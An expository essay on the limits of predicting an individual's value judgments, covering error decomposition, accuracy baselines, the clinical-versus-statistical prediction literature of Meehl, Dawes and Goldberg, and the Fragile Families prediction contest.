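# How predictable an individual's values are, and what that limits in AI

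## What an AI predicts when it models a person's values

A value model is any procedure that uses information about a person to predict her value judgments, such as whether she would call a lie justified, support a tax, or want doctors to switch off a ventilator. The procedure can be a husband's guess, a formula with three weights, or a large language model given two years of the person's messages. Psychologists, sociologists and doctors have tried to make predictions about individual people for decades. Companies now sell AI systems that act for one particular user, and these systems have to infer many times a day what the user would have wanted.

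How accurate a value model can be depends a good deal on what it predicts, and in everyday speech "values" means several different things.

### Values, preferences and judgments

In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to feeling and apply across particular actions and situations. Each person ranks them by importance. His theory has ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, highly important values are much more stable over time than less important ones.

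The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares options, in the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Preferences can be incomplete, as in the entry's example of a person who can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If a researcher asks her to choose one, she will probably do so, and the researcher will then score a value model's prediction against a preference she may never have had.

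A judgment is a verdict on a single case, such as that a joke is hateful or that a patient may refuse treatment. A person's values alone don't determine her judgments because, as Schwartz points out, almost any attitude or action bears on more than one value, and the trade-off among those values guides people. Two people can both rank self-direction first and security second and still disagree about assisted dying, because one pictures a lucid adult making a choice and the other pictures a frail patient with impatient relatives.

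Nearly all the evidence on value models concerns judgments or survey answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) set out to model individual people's values using six datasets of answers to American and British opinion questions, ratings of hate speech and toxic text, moral judgments, and choices between chatbot replies. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), is a partial exception. Its 1,052 American participants filled in surveys but also played five economic games for real money, so the researchers could score predictions against what people did. Survey answers are reasonable to study because they are inexpensive to collect and people can give them again later, but predicting them well does not by itself show that a model captures a person's deeper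 priorities.

Researchers also have to choose which of a person's answers to score a value model against. The answer she gives today is the easiest to collect. Her usual answer takes more work to collect because it has to be averaged over many askings. The answer she would give after careful reflection may be the one an assistant ought to serve, but nobody can simply look it up. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) separates a change of values that a person would endorse on further deliberation from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. If an advertising campaign shifts her opinion for a fortnight and the model keeps predicting the old one, the model is wrong about today's answer but may well be right about the one she would give on reflection.

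### Three uses for a model of one person

Personal assistants are the most familiar case. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among the tasks OpenAI's agents handle. The company opened the agents to more users in December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The technology relies partly on memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT records a user's preferences and constraints from past conversations, so that a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal plans and a wildlife photographer gets a Singapore itinerary with fewer crowded bars. In these examples, the user has already told the system what matters. It is harder to predict preferences she never mentioned, such as whether she'd take a cheaper hotel known for mistreating its staff or want a polite lie in a message to a friend.

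Researchers also use language models to simulate survey respondents. They give a model a description of a person and have it answer a questionnaire in that person's place. When the description comes from a real individual, they call the result a digital twin. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, note that a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars can, in principle, be approximated in minutes, and that product teams, marketers and policy analysts already make decisions with simulated respondents. Many of these users don't need accuracy about individuals. If a company wants to know what share of its customers would pay for a feature, errors about particular customers can cancel out. Those errors matter when someone treats the simulation as evidence about one named person.

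The highest-stakes use of a value model is predicting what a patient who cannot speak would want. For example, a woman is unconscious after a stroke and left no instructions, and her doctors need to know whether she would want to be kept alive on a machine. Usually her relatives answer for her. A value model could advise them, or give the doctors a prediction to compare with the family's opinion. The model's average accuracy offers little reassurance here, because the decision concerns one person and may be final, and she can't object to a wrong prediction the way an assistant's user can cancel a hotel booking.

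### Irreducible error and learning error

A standard statistical method separates two kinds of error in predictions about a person. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) used it in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* to interpret their interviews with 40 families whose children's school grades had been hard to predict. The method applies to any numerical outcome, including an answer to a moral question.

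Lundberg and colleagues call people observationally identical when a model receives the same information about each of them. The model gives them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the group's average outcome. A prediction for one member of the group can therefore miss because she is far from the average or because the model's estimate of the average is wrong.

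In symbols, let Y be a person's answer written as a number, X the information about her, and f̂ the prediction rule that the model learned. E stands for an average over people and over the samples a model might have learned from. Then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] \;=\; E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] \;+\; E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

or, in words, expected squared error equals irreducible error plus learning error. Irreducible error is the spread of answers among observationally identical people. Learning error is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true group average. To see why the two simply add up, write the miss as (Y − m) + (m − f̂), where m is the group's average, and square it. The cross term vanishes, because within each group the distances from the average cancel out.

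Irreducible error is the error that no better algorithm can remove once somebody has chosen the outcome to predict and the information to predict it from. It depends on both choices, so it isn't a fixed fact about human nature, even though the word "irreducible" makes it sound like one. New information that bears on the answer lowers it. Choosing a different outcome can lower it too. For example, a person's average answer over ten askings is easier to predict than her answer next Tuesday, because some of the day-to-day variation averages out.

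More data can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the same paper, distinguishes data on more people from more information about each person. Data on more people reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. More information about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because it divides people into many more groups. Ten yes-or-no questions sort people into 1,024 possible groups. Thirty questions make more than a billion, and most of those groups will contain nobody whose answer a model could have learned from. A language model may avoid some of this problem, since its training text contains a lot about which opinions tend to go together, but how much it avoids needs to be measured.

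### A worked example: assisted dying

Suppose 100 people have identical records, with the same age, region, party and answers to every earlier question, but 70 of them favour legal assisted dying and 30 oppose it. A model that has only these records must treat all 100 alike. Its best yes-or-no prediction is "favours" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. No algorithm can be expected to do better from those records, however much computing power it has, because nothing in them distinguishes the 30 from the 70.

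A model that predicts 70 supporters and 30 opponents, to match the real split, would get fewer of the 100 people right than one that predicts support for everyone. It has to pick its 30 opponents at random, so on average it gets 49 of the supporters and 9 of the opponents right, or 58 people in all, compared with 70.

The formula gives the same result. If "favours" is coded as 1 and "opposes" as 0, the best numerical prediction is 0.7, and the irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A badly trained model that predicts 0.9 for everyone adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. Better training can remove only the 0.04.

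Suppose the 100 people are also asked whether a person's life is ever theirs to end. Sixty say yes, of whom 58 favour assisted dying, and 40 say no, of whom 12 favour it. The best prediction is now "favours" for the 60 and "opposes" for the 40, which is right for 86 of the 100 people, and the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to about 0.10. This improvement comes entirely from the added information, since the people's views and the algorithm are unchanged. A perfectly chosen question would completely separate those who favour assisted dying from those who oppose it, provided that each person's view is settled enough for a question to reveal it. If some of the 100 would answer differently next week, it may be impossible to predict their answers from any earlier record.

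Sorensen and colleagues found that giving a language model examples of a person's own earlier ratings significantly improved its predictions of that person's other ratings in all four of their large datasets. Demographic descriptions generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helps a lot.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

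Whether 90% accuracy at predicting people's moral judgments is a good result depends on the questions. It could be remarkable on questions that divide people, but poor on questions such as whether it is wrong to rob an elderly neighbour, where answering "wrong" for everybody would score close to 100%. Accuracy should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is a simple prediction such as the most common answer or the average answer. A model has to beat this baseline before its accuracy is evidence that it captures anything specific to the person.

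Park and colleagues report how accurately several methods predicted people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Random guessing got 35% of the answers right. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone got 59.3%. A language model given each person's demographic details got 60.4%, which is much better than guessing but only 1.1 percentage points better than predicting the same answers for everyone.

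A tougher baseline uses demographics without any AI. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that takes any combination of demographic details and returns the most common answer among real people who share them. They argue that a figure for individual accuracy is "uninterpretable" without such a baseline.

Researchers often don't report whether a language model predicts people's answers better than the average answer does. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 empirical papers that used such predictions, only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. When Ahn and colleagues ran that comparison on four public datasets, the average answer beat the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points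 out of 100.

Raw accuracy can also hide progress. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a large test in which digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.746 for twins built from demographics alone. Ahn and colleagues rescored predictions from the same test after subtracting the average answer to each question, which left only the differences between people. The model with demographics accounted for 2.19% of the remaining variation, and the model with the full record accounted for 4.44%, about twice as much but still very little.

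### Inconsistency, missing information and unused information

A baseline marks the bottom of the useful range of scores. To get some idea of the top, researchers ask people the same questions again and measure how often they repeat their earlier answers. This retest agreement was 79.5% after two weeks in Park and colleagues' sample. It is a better comparison than 100%, though it isn't a strict limit on a model's score.

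Ahn and colleagues use more precise terms for answers on a numerical scale. A deviation is the difference between a person's answer to a question and the average answer. If the average support for assisted dying is 6 out of 10 and a man answers 9, his deviation is +3. The stable signal is the part of a deviation that persists when researchers ask the question again, and noise is the part that changes. If he answers 8 the next month while the average stays at 6, some of his +3 was noise. One pair of answers from one man can't show how much, so researchers estimate the shares of signal and noise from many people's answers to many questions. He may have misread a word, been unsure all along, or changed his mind for good reasons, so noise in this sense needn't be carelessness.

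Suppose an assistant turns down a charity's appeal on a user's behalf, and she says she would have given. The cause may be inconsistency, where her answer depends on the day and she would have turned the appeal down herself last week. It may be missing information, where she would have given on any day because the charity runs the hospice where her father died, but nothing the assistant had access to mentioned this. Or it may be unused information, where the hospice came up in a dozen of her messages and the model failed to use them. Given a fixed target and fixed records, inconsistency and missing information both count as irreducible error, and unused information counts as learning error. Her complaint sounds the same in all three cases, but asking her another question would help only with missing information, and a better model would help only with unused information. If her answer depends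 on the day, the developer has to decide which of her answers the assistant should predict.

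## Experts compared with simple formulas

Long before language models existed, psychologists had a way to test whether a predictor makes good use of its information. They gave an expert and a formula the same facts about a person and checked which predicted better. In an early case from 1920s Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to know which prisoners would offend again if paroled. He picked 21 facts about each man, including his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

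Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. His method required only arithmetic that any clerk could do, and it was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to stay out of trouble, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. For the men they expected to violate parole, the psychiatrists were correct for 30% and 51%, compared with 51% for the method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess made a prediction for every man.

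### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether, in general, experts who combine information in their heads predict better than a fixed rule that combines the same information. The information could be anything, including an interviewer's impressions, as long as someone had put it in a form the rule could use. Meehl limited the question to predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a law student will succeed or a patient will attempt suicide. In the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the rule did better than the experts or tied with them.

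Many psychologists thought the approach was mistaken. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. People make the same objection to value models when they say that nobody's conscience is a statistic. Allport was right that knowing more about the delinquent would change the estimate. But a parole board that doesn't know more still has to decide, and the 80% figure is the best guide it has. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill observed that doctors who call every patient unique also choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients.

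Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons, formulas were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two were within about five points in 48%, and experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 comparisons between mental health practitioners and statistical methods. The statistical methods did better in 52%, the practitioners in 10%, and the rest were about even. Using statistics improved accuracy by 13% on average.

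A more recent review of medical predictions, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), is less favourable to formulas. It covers 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting how patients would fare. The doctors were about as good as the models, and sometimes better, at discrimination, which means ranking the patients who go on to have the outcome above those who don't. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence. The comparison may also differ from Meehl's, since a doctor who has examined a patient can know things that nobody entered into the model.

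### Why the formulas do so well

Recht thinks the contest favours formulas "almost by definition", because researchers score it by average accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 people with identical records, the best prediction depended only on the 70–30 split, and a statistical rule works out such splits from past cases. An expert with the same records can at most equal the best rule.

Experts can't beat the best possible formula, but that they so often lose to crude ones needs a separate explanation. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes argued in 1979 that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors recorded the features of each patient's biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically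 no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

The doctors' mistake was learning error, since a better way of combining the features reduced it without any new facts about the patients.

### Equal weights and random weights

A linear formula multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called such a formula "proper" if researchers chose the weights to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights came from somewhere else, such as intuition or a table of random numbers.

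Dawes's example was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. He used students' test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how highly the faculty would later rate them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect linear prediction, and 0 would mean that the formula was no help. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could check this for only 23 of the 111 students. A fitted formula reached 0.38 on students whose ratings weren't used to fit it. A formula that gave the three measures equal weight reached 0.48.

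To see how equal weights can do so well, suppose that a researcher wants to predict how strongly people support assisted dying. Each person has answered three questions: whether a life is its owner's to end, how seldom she attends religious services, and how much she fears a long illness. The researcher puts the answers on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and codes them so that higher numbers point towards support. Call the answers a, b and c. Suppose also that they are uncorrelated with one another and that the best possible weights are 3, 2 and 1. The correlation between the best score, 3a + 2b + c, and the equal-weight score, a + b + c, is

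$$\frac{3\cdot1+2\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}}=\frac{6}{\sqrt{42}}\approx 0.93$$

If the best score has a correlation of 0.50 with people's actual support, the equal-weight score has a correlation of 0.93 × 0.50, or about 0.46. Putting the weights in exactly the wrong order, 1, 2 and 3, still gives about 0.36. Getting a direction wrong is much worse. If the researcher mistakenly thinks that people who believe their lives are their own are less likely to support assisted dying, and uses the weights −1, 1 and 1, the top of the fraction becomes −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, so the score has no correlation with support.

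The researcher has to estimate the best weights from a sample. With only 15 people, chance differences among them distort the estimates so much that the fitted formula's correlation in new people would be about 0.4, which is lower than equal weights achieve. With 60 people it would be about 0.48, and the fitted formula would start to outperform equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights need 15 to 20 people per predictor to do better than equal ones.

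A formula that is accurate on average can still make large errors about particular people. Suppose Anna's three answers are 1, 1 and −1, and Ben's are −1, 1 and 1. With equal weights, both score 1. With the best weights, Anna scores 4 and Ben scores 0, so an assistant that relied on equal weights would treat them as alike even though their views are quite different.

Dawes also used a formula to predict something closer to a value judgment, how happy people say they are with their marriages. The formula was the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy ones did. The formula's correlation with happiness ratings was 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was higher because those people rated their marriages after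 keeping the records. One of them decided to divorce when she realised that she was fighting more than loving. Keeping records for a study can apparently change the judgment being predicted.

Formulas that beat experts can still be poor predictors. A dean told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing" after hearing that the formula's correlation with faculty ratings was about 0.4 and the committee's about 0.2. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings and the committee for 4%. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the other 84% could be predicted, when later careers also depend on luck, colleagues and love affairs that nobody can know about at admission. The correlations don't show how much of the 84% is irreducible, and better information might have predicted some of it. Sociologists later found a similar pattern in a contest to predict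 children's lives, where a formula with four predictors came close to the best entries.

### The model of the judge

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires a record of them. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without such a record, if it was fitted to the expert's own judgments instead. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates the risk for a few hundred callers, and a researcher finds the weights on age, past attempts and other factors that best reproduce the ratings. This formula, a model of the judge, contains no information about who attempted suicide beyond what the psychologist already knew, so it seems unlikely to predict better than the psychologist.

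Goldberg tested the method on the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had completed a personality questionnaire that gave 11 scores, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every set of scores from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the formula's results and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86%. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists.

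The gain comes from consistency. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on two occasions, and these random swings can only lower her accuracy. The formula always gives the same scores the same rating. It also loses something, because a psychologist may correctly see that two scores mean more in combination than they do separately, and a linear formula can't represent that. Goldberg expressed the balance as

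$$\text{model's accuracy}-\text{judge's accuracy}=G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

where accuracy is the correlation with the true diagnoses. G is the correlation between the judge's formula and the best linear formula for the diagnoses. R_e is how well that best formula predicts the diagnoses, and R_s is how well a linear formula predicts the judge. C is the correlation between what the two linear formulas leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the judge's ratings, so it is positive if the judge has some real insight that a linear formula misses.

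For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. These values give a gain of about 0.07 from using the formula and a loss of about 0.05. The net improvement is small, from an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models.

Goldberg thought the improvement came from the formulas capturing each judge's underlying strategy and removing the noise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by keeping only the direction of each predictor and drawing the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set. These random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. The table gives the average correlations with the true outcome in five data sets.

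| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

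The judges' own choice of weights apparently added little in these studies, and the models did well mainly because they were consistent and counted each factor in the right direction. If very different weights produce nearly the same predictions, good predictions from a formula fitted to a person's judgments are poor evidence that its weights describe what matters to her.

### When the outcome is a value judgment

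In Goldberg's study, the hospital diagnosis settled who was right. No such record shows whether a younger patient should get a kidney before one who has waited longer. Suppose a formula fitted to a woman's past choices predicts that she'll favour the younger patient, but she favours the other one. The disagreement alone doesn't show why. She may have been careless, in which case the formula represents her values better than her answer does. She may also have had a reason that the formula leaves out, or she may have changed her mind.

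Whether the formula's consistency is an advantage depends on what the formula is meant to predict. It can't be more accurate than she is about the answer she gives today, but it may well be closer to her usual answer than she is on a bad day. If the aim is to predict her view after reflection, it would help to show her where she and the formula disagree and ask which verdict she stands by, although the discussion might change her view.

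Removing inconsistency also leaves a person's systematic mistakes in place. If a psychologist always gives too much weight to a patient's appearance, a formula fitted to her choices will do the same. Averaging several people's judgments can improve diagnosis, but it is not a safe way to predict one person's values. The average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical psychologist or the typical model, with a correlation of 0.35, because individual quirks cancelled out. Those quirks are mostly errors in a diagnosis, but in a person's values they may be what a personal assistant needs to know.

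When people can't agree on weights, equal ones are sometimes good enough for a decision. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over whether the police should switch to hollow-point bullets. The police and civil liberties groups each called on ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. The experts rated the available bullets on each goal, and the researchers weighted the three goals equally. This led them to a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. The method worked well partly because this bullet was better in both respects. Equal weights would have been much harder to defend if the council had needed to accept more injuries in exchange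 for safer police officers.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas, which is that a formula can leave out a fact that changes the prediction. Suppose a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, while the formula still gives 90%. Experts often say that their work is full of such cases.

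Meehl replied that experts may be good at noticing such exceptions, but researchers can count how often experts are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert overrules it in ten. If the formula's accuracy in those ten is also 80%, the expert corrects two errors and creates eight. She improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules. A broken leg is strong enough evidence to meet that standard easily, but Meehl doubted that a psychologist's impression of a patient often is.

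The objection is probably stronger for values. The hospice where the assistant's user lost her father is like the broken leg, and someone who knows about it should overrule the formula. Each such fact is rare, but most people's lives contain many of them, and a short list of predictors will leave out nearly all. Language models also weaken the old contrast between formula and expert, since they can read about the hospice in a message without anyone first turning it into a number. Their overrides still need the same count, because a model that can find a special reason in any message will also find many that make no difference.

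### Choosing who gets a kidney

Simple formulas may predict moral choices less well than they predict grades or diagnoses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their reasons. The descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Two of the comparisons came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when asked again.

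Much of what the participants said would fit a linear formula. Several added up points for each patient, and many thought that assigning priority weights to the facts best described what they were doing, although they couldn't say exactly what the weights were. But half of the 20 used cut-offs or otherwise transformed the facts. A participant might care whether a patient had any children to support but see no difference between one child and two, since the suffering would be enormous either way. For some, time on the waiting list mattered only from about five years, when they thought a patient on dialysis was in greater danger of dying. Others let one fact determine whether another mattered, counting dependents only if they were young.

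A linear formula has to give the second child the same weight as the first. If a researcher fits it to the choices of someone who cares only whether there are any children, the weight will be too low for the first child and too high for the second. Asking the person more questions of the same kind won't fix this. The researcher would have to replace the number of children with a yes-or-no entry, which requires first discovering that this person thinks that way. The six facts also form 15 pairs, any of which might interact, so a formula that allows for interactions needs many more answers from each person to avoid fitting noise.

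Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models don't accurately capture how people make moral decisions. Their conclusion is convincing about how people reason, but it doesn't establish how many choices such models would get wrong, because the study didn't fit formulas to the participants' choices and measure their accuracy. Linear formulas can predict well even when the true rule isn't linear. In the ellipse experiment in the table, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs. A formula with equal weights still reached a correlation of 0.97, because more of any feature always meant a higher value. The kidney comparisons are a harder test when some facts favour each patient, because a small error in a weight can then reverse the choice.

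The interviews also show why treating every inconsistency as noise is risky. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about what mattered as they talked. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A formula fitted to this person's earlier statements would miss a consideration that came from thinking harder. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. People who have to guess at missing details may guess differently next time, so some apparent carelessness could come from gaps in the question.

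### Experts are no ceiling for AI

Meehl compared experts with formulas of only a few terms, so his results are weak evidence of how well a much more capable system could predict. More capable systems have now been compared directly with doctors. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Earlier in the year, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency cases, as reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

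The physicians in the Microsoft study worked alone, without the specialists or hospital teams who normally handle such cases. The cases were simulated, so the study did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Even so, the gap between the system and the physicians is far larger than the typical advantage of a formula in Meehl's literature.

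MAI-DxO also did work that the earlier researchers had reserved for people. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and Dawes thought their special skill was knowing what to look for. The system had to name a disease without a short list of options, and it chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. An assistant with the same skills could ask its user about the hospice, or whether a second child makes any difference to her. It could therefore reduce missing information as well as learning error. But a user may not have a settled view to find, whereas a medical case has a diagnosis.

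## Contests to predict life outcomes from rich data

Even when a formula predicts better than an expert, someone else might predict much better than both. Sociologists have tried to rule this out by inviting hundreds of researchers to predict the same outcomes from the same data. The outcomes were mostly facts about people's lives, such as school grades and births, so the contests bear on value models only by analogy. But they are a good test of how much a long, detailed record reveals about one person.

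### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its researchers collected data at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later teachers and the children, and visited homes to give psychological tests and observe the neighbourhood. By early 2017 they had gathered the age-15 data but not released it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest in that interval, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

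Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15 to fit their models. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the other half. They used some of these families for a public leaderboard and saved the rest for the final scoring, so that nobody could win by tuning a model to the families that decided the result. In the end, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine-learning methods designed purely for accuracy.

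The score, R², compares a model with the average-answer baseline:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y is a family's actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, ȳ is the average in the training data, and the sums run over the held-out families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Salganik and colleagues report these best scores:

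| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 0.23 |
| School grades | 0.19 |
| Grit, or the child's perseverance | 0.06 |
| Eviction from the home | 0.05 |
| Caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 |

A score of 0.19 means that the team's squared errors were 19% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. The square root of the remaining 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical error was only 10% smaller, even with thousands of facts about each child's first nine years. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the organisers used the same families to pick each winner and to report its score.

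The organisers also compared the entries with a stronger baseline. An expert on families chose four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, recorded at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age 9. A standard regression on these four predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. As in Dawes's studies, a few sensible predictors were enough to get most of the accuracy that anyone achieved.

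### Why every team missed the same families

The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique. All the teams predicted most families well and missed the same few.

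This is partly a result of how squared error is calculated. Suppose 6% of families are evicted and the records give little indication of which ones. A sensible model gives every family a probability near 6%. Its squared error is 0.94², or about 0.88, for a family that loses its home, and 0.06², or about 0.004, for one that doesn't. Another team's model might give 4% or 9%, which changes the error for the evicted family only to 0.92 or 0.83. The hardest cases to predict were indeed the families with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

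The arithmetic doesn't explain why every team made large errors on the same families. If one method had found a sign of coming eviction that the others overlooked, it would have had small errors on families that the others got wrong. Combining the entries didn't help much, since averaging only cancels errors that differ. The teams' choice among the available algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain the poor predictions. The remaining error may still have been reducible, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and would all have missed a pattern too faint to find in so small a sample.

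### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, across three cities, to find out what the predictions of school grades had missed. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below what the contest's most accurate algorithm had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. Two researchers attended each interview. The one who led it didn't know how the child's grades compared with the prediction, which made it harder to steer the family towards an explanation.

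Some of the surprises came from events after the last measurement, which the data could not have included. Bella's parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs, and her mother remembered a friendly child who went to school and played. After the survey at age nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. By 15 Bella was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out.

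Charles's trouble was much smaller. He attended school online, usually in the family dining room with a parent nearby, and did well. During the term the survey happened to cover, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead of studying. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His mother ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered to As. The prediction badly missed the contest's target, which was that term's average, but it was probably closer than the average was to how Charles usually did at school. If the organisers had chosen several years' grades as the target, the prediction might not have counted as a failure.

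In other families the important facts already existed by age 9, but the survey didn't ask about them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol at a better school. Her GPA was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Lundberg and colleagues looked for a few extra questions that would have greatly improved predictions across families, and didn't find any. One boy had a wealthy family in another state as mentors, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. Questions about circumstances this specific would improve the predictions for very few children.

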